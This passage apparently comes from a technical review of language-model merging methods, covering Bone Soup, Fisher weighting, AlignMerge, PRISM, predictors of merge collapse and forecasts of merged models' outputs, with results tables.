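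| Merging method | All updates similar | One long update | One long update, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 49.2 | 84.4 |

Accuracy recovers almost completely, which is good evidence that the update's length caused the loss, although these results don't separate the effects of shrinking and the extra training. The repair needs little training, since accuracy recovered within about 100 steps. Shrinking is also safer than stretching the short updates. Individual models kept their accuracy over a wide range of reductions, but did worse than the model before fine-tuning when their updates were stretched to three times the original length.

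The paper's explanation is less convincing. It relies on the fact that the sum of a short update and a long one at right angles points almost entirely along the long one. If the long update is 5 times the length of the short one, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the long update and 0.20 with the short one. But the sum still contains all of the short update. As in the earlier example with two weights, the long update does harm only if it also affects the short update's task.

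*Task Alignment* (2026) uses a simpler baseline that rescales every update to the length of the shortest before averaging. In its vision experiments, every merging method did best on the pair of tasks whose updates were the smallest and the most similar in length, so the result can't show which of the two properties helped. The *DisTaC* experiments covered only classification. Neither paper shows whether giving the helpfulness and harmlessness updates the same length improves the trade-off between the two goals.

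Equal lengths don't prevent dilution either. *MAGIC* (2025) targets dilution by calibrating magnitudes, because merging changes the size of both the updates and the features they produce. But it is worth checking how much of a merged update is left before scaling it up. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging unrelated updates left so little that multiplying the result by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 barely mattered, so a merge can look stable simply because it has hardly moved from the starting checkpoint.

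### Training the endpoints on mixed rewards

Bone Soup, the method of Xie and colleagues, targets the gap between the straight line and the curve of retrained models. It trains each endpoint on a mixture of all the rewards, with one dominant reward whose share is β. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The other rewards split the remainder equally. For two rewards and β = 0.6, the weights are:

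| | Endpoint 1 | Endpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on R1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight on R2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A table like this is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. As long as β isn't 0.5, the matrix has an inverse, so every preference corresponds to exactly one set of merging coefficients. Bone Soup picks the coefficients that reproduce the user's mix of rewards. For two rewards, this means solving (1−β)(1−λ) + βλ = µ, which gives

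λ = (µ − (1−β)) / (2β − 1)

With β = 0.6, a user preference of µ = 0.5 gives λ = 0.5, and µ = 0.6 gives λ = 1, which is the second endpoint unblended. But µ = 1 requires λ = 3, and µ = 0 requires λ = −2. Eight of the 11 evenly spaced preferences in the experiments would require extrapolating beyond the endpoints, so Bone Soup mostly extrapolates at this setting. Interpolation alone covers only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6.

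Bringing the endpoints closer together reduces the second-order error, which is proportional to λ(1−λ) times the squared distance between them. If the ideal weights move at a constant rate as µ changes, the endpoints at β = 0.6 are a fifth as far apart as specialists trained on single rewards, and the error at the midpoint is 1/25 as large. The next table gives the size of the error as a multiple of the squared distance between the specialists.

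| Endpoints | Error at µ = 0.5 | Error at µ = 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward specialists | 0.25 | 0 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| β = 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The columns always add up to 0.25, so mixing the rewards moves the error from the middle of the range to its ends. In the two-parameter example described earlier, β = 0.6 reduces the loss at µ = 0.5 from 0.90 to less than 0.001, but the loss for a user who wants only the first reward is then 0.87.

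Xie and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Llama-2-7B, which served as an assistant and a summarizer, and on T5-large, which answered questions from given texts. Hypervolume here measures the area under the front, so higher is better. Controllability is the share of preference pairs for which every reward changes in the direction the user asked for, so it tests monotonicity.

| Trade-off | Hypervolume: rewarded soup | Hypervolume: Bone Soup | Controllability: rewarded soup | Controllability: Bone Soup |
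|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factual and relevant answers | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complete and relevant answers | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Factual and complete answers | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Bone Soup has a larger hypervolume than the rewarded soup in all six cases. The rewarded soup's controllability score for helpfulness and harmlessness is 0.84, which means that about nine of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 settings were in the wrong order. The rewarded soup was therefore not monotonic on the trade-off that matters most here. Bone Soup removed this failure, but was slightly less controllable than the rewarded soup on the last two tasks.

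The comparison with retraining covers only question answering. The retrained models' hypervolumes were 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, lower even than the rewarded soups'. But these fronts had only two or three models each, and adding models can only increase hypervolume, so the lower values aren't evidence that retraining is worse. Xie and colleagues judge from the plotted fronts that Bone Soup comes close to retraining on all three trade-offs and surpasses it on two. The results were reasonably consistent across three random seeds.

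### What Bone Soup repaired

Logit mixing used single-reward endpoints, as rewarded soups did, but averaged the models' logits instead of their weights. Its hypervolumes on the first three trade-offs were 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62, almost the same as those of rewarded soups. If averaging weights had been the main problem, logit mixing should have done much better, so the endpoints themselves were more likely the limiting factor.

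The training curves support this. The endpoint trained on a mixture dominated by factuality ended up more factual than the one trained on factuality alone. With a single reward, KL rose faster and triggered early stopping sooner. Xie and colleagues think that several rewards correct one another's errors. So part of the benefit may come from better training rather than from the shape of the interpolation path.

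The exact form of the matrix seems to matter little. Xie and colleagues also tried eight randomly constructed mixtures, and the rewarded soup ranked below all of them on all three question-answering trade-offs. The effect of the coefficients is harder to judge. When they kept the new endpoints but set λ = µ, the front was worse than the rewarded soup's on the trade-off between factuality and completeness and slightly better on the other two. But with β = 0.6, setting λ = µ confines the blends to the middle fifth of the preference range. This narrower range could explain the result even if none of the blends is a bad compromise.

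Some of Bone Soup's gain over rewarded soups may come from its final step. This step moves the merged model a further 10 to 50 percent away from the starting checkpoint, with the amount chosen on validation data. In theory, it acts like a weaker KL penalty, which should raise the rewards of almost any blend, and it did improve Bone Soup's front on helpfulness and harmlessness. Xie and colleagues describe the step only for their own method. Applying it to rewarded soups as well, or comparing models at equal KL, would show whether it explains part of the gain.

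Interpolation still requires one full training run per objective. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) contrasts this with retraining, which requires one per preference. Choosing β requires additional training. Xie and colleagues trained endpoints at three values of β for 20 percent of the usual steps each, which for two objectives adds the equivalent of 1.2 full runs if none of that training is reused.

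### A separate coefficient for each layer or parameter

The quadratic theory predicts a loss whenever different parameters need different coefficients. Fisher-weighted averaging, which Matena and Raffel introduced in 2022, gives each parameter its own:

λʲ = µF2ʲ / ((1−µ)F1ʲ + µF2ʲ)

F1ʲ and F2ʲ are the diagonal entries for parameter j in the two endpoints' Fisher matrices, and they measure how sensitive each endpoint's output probabilities are to that parameter. If the harmless endpoint is nine times as sensitive to a parameter as the helpful one, then at µ = 0.5 the blend gives the harmless endpoint's value 90 percent of the weight.

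This is Lemma 3's formula with Fisher values in place of the curvatures. The substitution can be justified for RLHF because the penalized reward falls in proportion to the KL divergence from the optimal policy. For small changes in the weights, the Fisher matrix determines that divergence, so it also gives the curvature of the penalized reward at its peak. This argument assumes that the endpoint has reached its optimum, and the method ignores the Fisher matrix's off-diagonal entries.

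Fisher weighting probably won't help when two endpoints are close together and we measure both on the same prompts, because their Fisher values will be nearly equal. Every λʲ is then close to µ, and the result is close to a plain blend.

Unlike plain averaging, Fisher weighting requires computing gradients for each endpoint on some sample prompts and storing one number per weight. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, included it as a baseline when they merged a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B with specialized versions. The Fisher-weighted merge produced toxic responses 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.7 percent for the plain average, and scored about the same on instructions and reasoning. If unequal curvature was a cause of the safety loss, correcting for it this way removed only a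 small part of that loss.

Using separate coefficients for whole layers has had mixed results. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, giving each group of layers its own coefficient consistently produced a better trade-off than plain averaging. This supports the idea that a single coefficient limits the trade-off, but only for the easier case of blending a model with its own starting checkpoint.

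AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each layer by making the merged model's predictions more confident on unlabelled inputs. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) tested it on images and text in *Learning Not to Interfere*. On eight image-classification tasks, it scored 81.1 percent, while task arithmetic scored 71.1. On five specialized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averaged 58.4, while task arithmetic averaged 65.1, and its instruction-following score fell to 18.1. The researchers suggest that a confident response may still ignore the instructions. Extra coefficients help only if they are chosen by a good criterion, and one that works for classification may be useless for generated text.

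### Constraining the merge to protect safety

Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, targets a loss of safety when someone merges a safe model with specialists. It starts from an instruction-tuned model and searches for a change in its weights that minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. The distance from the merged model to each of the models being merged, measured with the Fisher matrix.
2. A penalty for moving in the directions that most affect responses to safety prompts.
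3. A penalty if an alignment score falls below a set budget.

The score, called AQI, measures how cleanly the model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe responses. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Model | AQI | Toxic responses | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 0.78 | 6.1% | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.55 | 25.8% | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.57 | 24.1% | 83.1 | 80.3 |
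| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7% | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| MergeAlign | 0.73 | 10.5% | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 82.0 | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the direction penalty | 0.70 | 14.7% | 82.6 | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the budget | 0.71 | 13.9% | 82.3 | 79.0 |

AlignMerge is nearly as safe as the safety model and nearly as capable as the specialists. The averages for four other model families show a similar pattern. AQI isn't independent evidence because AlignMerge optimizes it directly, but toxicity also fell and a language model's ratings improved.

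It is less clear that the geometry caused the improvement. The first term uses the same Fisher matrix for every model, so the matrix cancels and the minimum is an ordinary weighted average, as the paper's derivation shows. Giving models with higher AQI more weight in that average is just a choice of coefficients. MergeAlign, as Roy and colleagues describe it, only chooses coefficients, tuning one per model on synthetic safety data. It reduced toxicity by 12.2 points, compared with 14.4 for AlignMerge. Most of the repair may therefore have been possible without the extra terms.

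Adding the budget raised AQI from 0.71 to 0.77, which is also puzzling. Under the formula, the budget can be no higher than the instruction-tuned model's AQI, which was 0.62. The version without a budget already scored above that, so adding one should have changed nothing. The experiments may have used a stricter budget than the formula allows.

AlignMerge needs labelled safety examples, two Fisher estimates and an optimization for each merge, although the estimates can be reused with new specialists. The experiment shows that a merge can keep more safety than a plain average does. It doesn't show that the result is the best available compromise, because Roy and colleagues didn't vary the balance between safety and capability or retrain a model for comparison.

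### Adapting each model before the merge

Even after equalizing lengths, an update trained for one task still changes outputs on other tasks' inputs. Ramesh and colleagues address this by training each model a little further on unlabelled prompts before merging. Each model learns to reproduce its original predictions on its own task's prompts and the starting checkpoint's predictions on the other tasks' prompts.

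Their clearest test of what caused the failure used image classifiers. They took a model that reads house numbers with 97.6 percent accuracy, kept its own update unchanged, and added the updates of seven other models at full strength. Accuracy fell to 41.0 percent. When they added adapted versions of the seven updates instead, accuracy was 94.9 percent. The house-number model's own update was the same both times, so it can't have caused the drop. However, this is task arithmetic at full strength, which is a harsher test than interpolation.

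They then adapted the five specialized Llama models, which covered instructions, code, maths, safety and multilingual questions.

| Merging method | Average score: original models | Average score: adapted models | Instructions: original models | Instructions: adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 65.1 | 66.9 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 54.6 |
| AdaMerging | 58.4 | 68.9 | 18.1 | 60.1 |

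The specialists averaged 66.5, and the instruction specialist scored 60.8. Adaptation also improved the average for two other merging methods, and for all five on Gemma-2-9B. Because the repair was tested with other people's merging methods, this is better evidence than a result for a single new pipeline. Safety did not need repair, since the Llama model merged with task arithmetic scored 90.9 on the safety benchmark before adaptation, higher than the safety specialist's 84.6.

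The main experiments adapted the models on unlabeled test prompts, but the use of test prompts probably doesn't explain the gains. In a comparison on image tasks, inputs from the training data worked slightly better than test inputs, and even unrelated photographs gave about half the benefit. Adapting each language model took 500 steps on one H200 GPU. Adding another objective later would mean adapting the existing models again, because each would have to learn not to alter behavior on the new prompts.

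The method depends on the tasks having different prompts. It could suit a pair of endpoints where one should change only answers to harmful requests and the other only answers to ordinary requests. It doesn't suit rewards such as factuality and completeness, which score the same answer to the same question. With those rewards, each model would have to match both its original probabilities and the starting checkpoint's on the same prompts. Under the equal weighting that Ramesh and colleagues used, it could at best match an even average of the two, so the adaptation would dilute both endpoints before they were merged.

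## Studies of many merges and of released models

The repairs in the last section apply to merges that have already failed. Someone choosing among dozens of released models would want to know beforehand which combinations will fail, because building and testing each one takes time. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the weights, the models' internal activations and forecasts of their outputs.

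### A score computed from the weights

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, propose a score computed from the weights alone. They first shrink every update to the length of the shortest one. They then calculate each weight's variance across the K models' updates and call it interference. This variance is the average squared change minus the square of the average change, so it measures how much of the average squared change is lost when the updates are averaged.

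Interference has two parts, cancellation and dispersion. Cancellation arises when models change a weight in opposite directions. Dispersion is the remaining interference, for example when one model changes a weight and the others don't. The changes below are invented.

| Changes in two models | Average | Interference | Cancellation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
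| +4 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| +4 and −2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| +4 and −4 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The score for a whole merge is c√(I/K), where I is the mean interference, K is the number of models, and c is the coefficient that multiplies the average update before it is added to the starting checkpoint. The formula treats the models' disagreements as independent noise around a shared signal, so averaging K models leaves noise with a variance of I/K. Multiplying the average by c also multiplies the noise's standard deviation, √(I/K), by c.

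For two models, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between them, so the score is about 0.35c times the typical difference between the two scaled endpoints in each weight. The score therefore measures a distance much like the one that determines the second-order error in interpolation.

Lee and colleagues usually set c to 1/K, so a merge of two equally long updates keeps a quarter of each. Interpolation at λ = 0.5 keeps half of each, which corresponds to c = 1. Their default merges are therefore a milder test than interpolation.

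### Seven destructive merges

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four model families. They called a merge destructive if its average on six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the starting checkpoint, or if its perplexity exceeded 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other 15 scored at most about a point below the starting checkpoint. Six of the destructive merges combined publicly released models from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows all seven destructive merges, followed by two harmless ones. PRISM is the repair described below.

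| Merge | Score × 1,000 | Starting checkpoint | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B: Japanese + medical | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B: Math + Coder | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 7B: Math + Coder | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 7B: R1-Distill + Coder | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 7B: Math-PRM + Coder | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 7B: Math + Finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
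| Qwen 7B: Coder + Coder-Instruct | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B: math + chat | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 8B: Tulu-3 + Tulu-3-DPO | 0.002 | 59.3 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Lee and colleagues used nine merges to set a threshold of 1.9, which flags the first five destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 more merges before evaluating them and got 12 right. Predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right. Two of their three correct warnings were for merges of Coder with descendants of Qwen2.5-Math, which closely resemble a merge used to set the threshold.

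The third correct warning is more informative. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B further, one on Japanese web text and the other on medical abstracts. Merging them after a billion tokens each did no harm. After roughly another billion at five times the learning rate, both models had improved in their own domains, but their merge scored 20 points below the starting checkpoint. Further training can therefore improve both models and still make their merge much worse.

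The score missed two destructive merges. One combined Coder with Coder-Instruct, a further-trained version of Coder, so the two updates are almost identical and hardly interfere. The merge amounts to applying about half of Coder's large update to the starting checkpoint, which was enough to cause a collapse. Part of the damage may come from a mismatch between layers, because these merges change only the feed-forward weights and keep the starting checkpoint's attention weights.

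A threshold low enough to catch Math + Finance, at 0.65, would also have flagged the harmless version of the Japanese and medical merge, which scored 0.70. When Lee and colleagues replaced interference in the formula with the size of the updates, measured as the mean squared update, the new score separated all 22 outcomes.

Measures of direction were misleading, because destructive merges tended to show less sign conflict than harmless ones. Opposite signs do little harm when the weight changes are tiny. For example, cancellation made up 72 percent of the interference among eight models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned, yet the merged model matched the starting checkpoint.

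"Harmless" is also a weak standard. Adding Qwen2.5-Instruct to the Math and Coder merge lowered the score from 4.25 to 0.04 and prevented the collapse, but mainly because the method had shrunk all three updates to the length of the shortest.

For endpoints trained with reinforcement learning, the score should be very low. If their updates are 0.1 percent of the weights' size and at right angles to each other, and a typical weight is 0.02, the score at c = 1 is about 0.01 on the table's scale, or 1/190 of the threshold. But a low score doesn't rule out a dip. The same estimate gives 0.56 for the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, whose weights differ by about 8 percent. That is also below the threshold, but instruction following on the path between them fell almost 15 points below the worse endpoint.

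### What PRISM repairs

PRISM, Lee and colleagues' repair, averages the updates first and then removes most of the result:

1. It calculates a threshold for each layer, about six times the layer's typical interference.
2. It sets every averaged change below the threshold to zero and reduces the others by the size of the threshold.
3. If fewer than 0.1 percent of a matrix's changes survive, it lowers the threshold to the smallest of the largest 0.1 percent and repeats the second step.
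4. It multiplies the result by c and adds it to the starting checkpoint.

PRISM does not change the plain average if cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the interference, so it could not repair the two merges that the score had missed.

PRISM restored the other five destructive merges to within about half a point of the starting checkpoint. But in the Math and Coder merge, the 0.1 percent minimum applied in every layer, so interference did not determine how many changes survived. The remaining update was 2.2 percent as long as the plain average. When Lee and colleagues shrank the plain average evenly to that length, it scored 68.1 on the six benchmarks, compared with PRISM's 67.8. On those benchmarks, moving most of the way back to the starting checkpoint explains the recovery.

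Tests that require writing out a solution show how much of the endpoints' skill is missing after merging. The first two columns below are maths benchmarks and the last two are coding benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Math | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coder | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Plain average | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
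| PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM scores far higher than the plain average but lower than the starting checkpoint on all four. Under a different prompt and scoring procedure, it slightly outperformed the starting checkpoint on the coding benchmark HumanEval (65.9 against 62.8, or about five problems). PRISM therefore prevents a collapse, but there is little sign that the merged model combines the two specialists' skills.

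As the coefficient c increased, the plain average's mean score on the six benchmarks fell from 63.4 at c = 0.3 to 49.5 at 0.5, 35.1 at 0.7 and 28.8 at 1.0. At c = 1.0, the setting closest to the midpoint of an interpolation path, the model solved none of the problems in any of the four generation tests.

### Differences in internal representations

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in what the models compute rather than in their weights. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of eight classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, then merged the eight versions of each model using five methods. They also merged random groups of eight adapters for Mistral-7B. For each task, they measured how much performance the merged model lost relative to the model fine-tuned for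 that task.

The same tasks tended to fail under every merging method. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 94.5 percent on sentiment classification, but from 78.9 to 19.7 percent on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. The choice of method had no statistically significant effect overall, but it sometimes made a large difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain averaging lost 22 percent of the specialists' performance, while DARE, which discards weight changes at random, lost 66 percent.

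Some of these failures may come from how the models answer rather than what they know. WNLI has two possible answers, so a model that had forgotten the task would score about 50 percent. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, all five merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 63.2 percent, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question.

To find a predictor of the losses from merging, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They ran the specialists on five examples from each task and measured the distance between their last-layer activations. Larger distances were associated with larger losses, with a p-value of 0.001 for plain averaging. The p-values were 0.46 for both sign conflict and cosine similarity, and 0.10 for a measure based on the size of the differences.

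With 28 pairs, those p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.59, 0.15 and 0.32. The distance between activations therefore explains about a third of the variation, but 28 pairs are too few to establish firmly that it explains more than the size measure. Each specialist also appears in seven pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-values.

The measure was useful for choosing models. In one group of adapters, one task had lost 71 percent of its performance. When Cao and colleagues replaced it with tasks whose activations were more similar to the others', the worst loss fell to 18 or 19 percent.

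Their theorem is weaker support. It states that if two specialists' activations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from those of one specialist. But this follows from the triangle inequality and applies equally to a model trained on both tasks, which may do both well with activations quite different from the specialists'. The theorem also assumes that every blend has a low training loss, which rules out much of the collapse it is meant to explain.

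*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) combines 28 measures of how two models relate to predict how well they will merge. For image classifiers, its predictions correlated with merge success at 0.45 to 0.70 on tasks not used to fit the predictor. Measures based on gradients were the most consistent, but the best combination depended on the merging method, so a predictor fitted to one method may be misleading for another.

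*Will it Merge?* (2026) instead treats mergeability as a property of a single update, though it also examines whether the other updates matter. The other updates clearly mattered in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen2.5-Math merged harmlessly with a medical model and a role-playing model, but not with Coder or Finance.

### Forecasting changes in outputs

It is also possible to predict the outputs themselves. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, start with a model trained for task A and ask what happens when someone adds a fraction α of the update for task B. For a small α, the change in outputs is approximately

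α J(θA) τB

J(θA) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights of model A, and τB is model B's update. Software can calculate the product J(θA)τB directly, without computing every derivative or building the merged model.

Hidekel and Raviv tested the forecast on 30 ordered pairs of CLIP image classifiers. At α = 0.4, its average error in predicting accuracy was 0.30 percentage points, half the error from assuming no change. It flagged 75 percent of the images whose predicted label would change, and 68 percent of the images it flagged did change label. Across pairs, the forecast's correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between the updates.

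The forecast must use the slopes at the model that receives the update. Suppose an attention score is qk, and update B raises q by 0.1. If k is 0.1 in the starting checkpoint, a forecast using that checkpoint's slopes has the score rising by 0.01. But if training on task A has changed k to −0.2, adding B actually lowers the score by 0.02. Hidekel and Raviv measured the cosine between forecast and actual changes in the outputs.

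| Models | Slopes at the receiving model | Slopes at the starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, language | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M, language | 0.92 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B, language | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

The failure at the starting checkpoint depended mostly on how far back that point lay along model A's own update, rather than on its distance from the receiving model. Slopes taken equally far from the receiving model, but in a random direction, gave a cosine of 0.945. The slopes changed early, and the response to the other update turned by more than 45 degrees within about 16 training steps.

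An interpolated model is θ1 + λ(θ2 − θ1), so the same method can forecast it from the first endpoint, θ1. This works best for small λ. For complete merges of six image classifiers, one forecast missed the accuracy by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. Taking slopes at two points along the path reduced the error to 1.1–3.2 points.

Hidekel and Raviv also used the forecasts to choose coefficients. Their method, LR-Merge, starts from an existing merge and calculates how its outputs respond to each update. It holds those responses fixed while it searches for coefficients that make the merged model's outputs agree with the specialists' on unlabelled examples. It then recalculates the responses and repeats the search once. On six image tasks, this raised the average accuracy of one standard merge by 3.1 points and took about 16 minutes. Running the same search to convergence on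 the merged network itself gained 3.2 points but took 57 minutes. When they calculated the responses at the starting checkpoint instead of at the existing merge, accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

The language results come from small pilots with LoRA adapters. In these pilots, the forecast ranked changes in the loss on fixed texts but did not predict which freely generated responses would get worse, so it could miss the abrupt changes in behaviour described earlier.

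### Interference in the outputs

Measuring interference can give the wrong diagnosis even after a merge has been built. As described earlier, Zhu removed the interaction between two updates from the activations of collapsed models, but the models stayed collapsed. He also tested whether the interaction's effect on the outputs was a useful warning sign. To measure this effect, he added up the changes in logits that each update causes alone, compared this prediction with the merged model's actual output, and divided the discrepancy by the size of the separate effects.

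This ratio depended heavily on the prompt format. Putting the same prompts in an instruction template reduced measured interference about twentyfold, even though the updates interacted more strongly inside the model. With six merged tasks instead of two, the template increased it. Among collapsed merges, the ratio differed by less than 2 percent between merging methods whose behaviour scores were 0.6 to 0.9 apart. Two measures of deviation in internal activations ranked the methods correctly.

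### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues attribute collapse to disagreement between updates, Cao and colleagues to differences in representations, and Zhu to the separate effects of each update. These explanations conflict less than they seem. Lee and colleagues' results are better explained by the size of the updates than by their disagreement, and the merge of Coder and Coder-Instruct failed with almost no disagreement between updates. Both results fit Zhu's conclusion that each update does its damage separately.

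Differences between the models probably explain why update size predicted so well for Lee and colleagues and less clearly for Cao and colleagues. Lee and colleagues combined released models whose training ranged from light fine-tuning to extensive further pretraining, and their scores varied more than a thousandfold. Cao and colleagues' 28 pairs came from one starting checkpoint and eight tasks in one benchmark, so their updates probably varied much less in size. Distance between activations can also reflect update size, because a larger update usually moves the activations further.

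The studies also define failure differently. Lee and colleagues compare a merge with its starting checkpoint, while Cao and colleagues compare it with its endpoints, the specialist models being merged. A merge that loses everything its endpoints learned can therefore count as harmless by the first comparison but counts as a failure by the second. Dilution alone may explain many of the losses in Cao and colleagues' eight-model merges. The comparison with the endpoints matters more to someone trading one goal against another.

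The studies all find that sign conflict is a poor predictor, which fits the results on T5 and BERT described earlier. None shows that a low score on any measure guarantees a good compromise. A linear forecast comes closest to what a user needs because it predicts performance on each task separately, but the evidence for it comes mainly from image classifiers.

### Released models and unpublished failures

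Developers also merge models while training the ones they release. Lee and colleagues cite Cohere's Command A, a 2025 language model for businesses, as an example. A successful release is evidence that merging can be useful, but the finished model doesn't show how well its first merge worked. The developer may have tried many coefficients, and training after the merge can repair damage or add abilities that neither endpoint had.

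When a search is automated, the number of merges tried can be counted. In his doctoral thesis, *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) reports that the search behind EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merged Japanese model, evaluated 1,000 candidates. He estimates that this would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card. His own method evaluated 175 candidates on 100 questions each in 21 hours. Its best model solved 42 percent of a set of Japanese maths problems, compared with 49 percent for EvoLLM-JP-7B.

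Crisostomi also merged maths models with models for other languages. The searched merges beat both endpoints by 10 to 20 percent, while merges with standard methods often did worse than the endpoints. The searched merges alone would therefore give a much better impression of merging than the standard methods would on the same models.

Developers seldom describe their failed merges publicly, so released merges are a biased sample. Suppose a developer merges 20 pairs of models, 15 of the merges fail, and the developer releases the other five. An outsider who studies only the released models sees a success rate of 100 percent instead of 25 percent, and cannot learn from them what predicts failure.

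Choosing the highest-scoring merge can also make it look better than it is. Suppose 175 merges all have a true accuracy of 40 percent and each answers 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 53 percent by luck. Real merges resemble one another and answer the same questions, so the effect is usually smaller, but a developer still needs to test the chosen merge on new questions.

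The same bias can affect merging tools. Crisostomi's method reduces the number of evaluations by assuming that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its endpoints' abilities. He acknowledges that interference can break this assumption, but defends it because the search looks only for merges that improve performance. The assumption may be reasonable for finding good merges, but it makes the estimates unsuitable for predicting bad ones.

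Cao and colleagues avoided much of this bias by merging 25 random groups of eight adapters, chosen before they saw any results. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 percent of its performance, and only one group kept the loss on every task within 10 percent. Failure is less common for a single task than for the worst of eight. If each task independently had a 13 percent chance of losing more than 30 percent, about two thirds of the groups would contain at least one such loss.

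These rates don't apply to a pair of models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, because each merge combined eight adapters for unrelated tasks. Lee and colleagues' larger collection of released models doesn't provide rates for such a pair either, because they tested capabilities and, as they note, did not measure safety behaviour.
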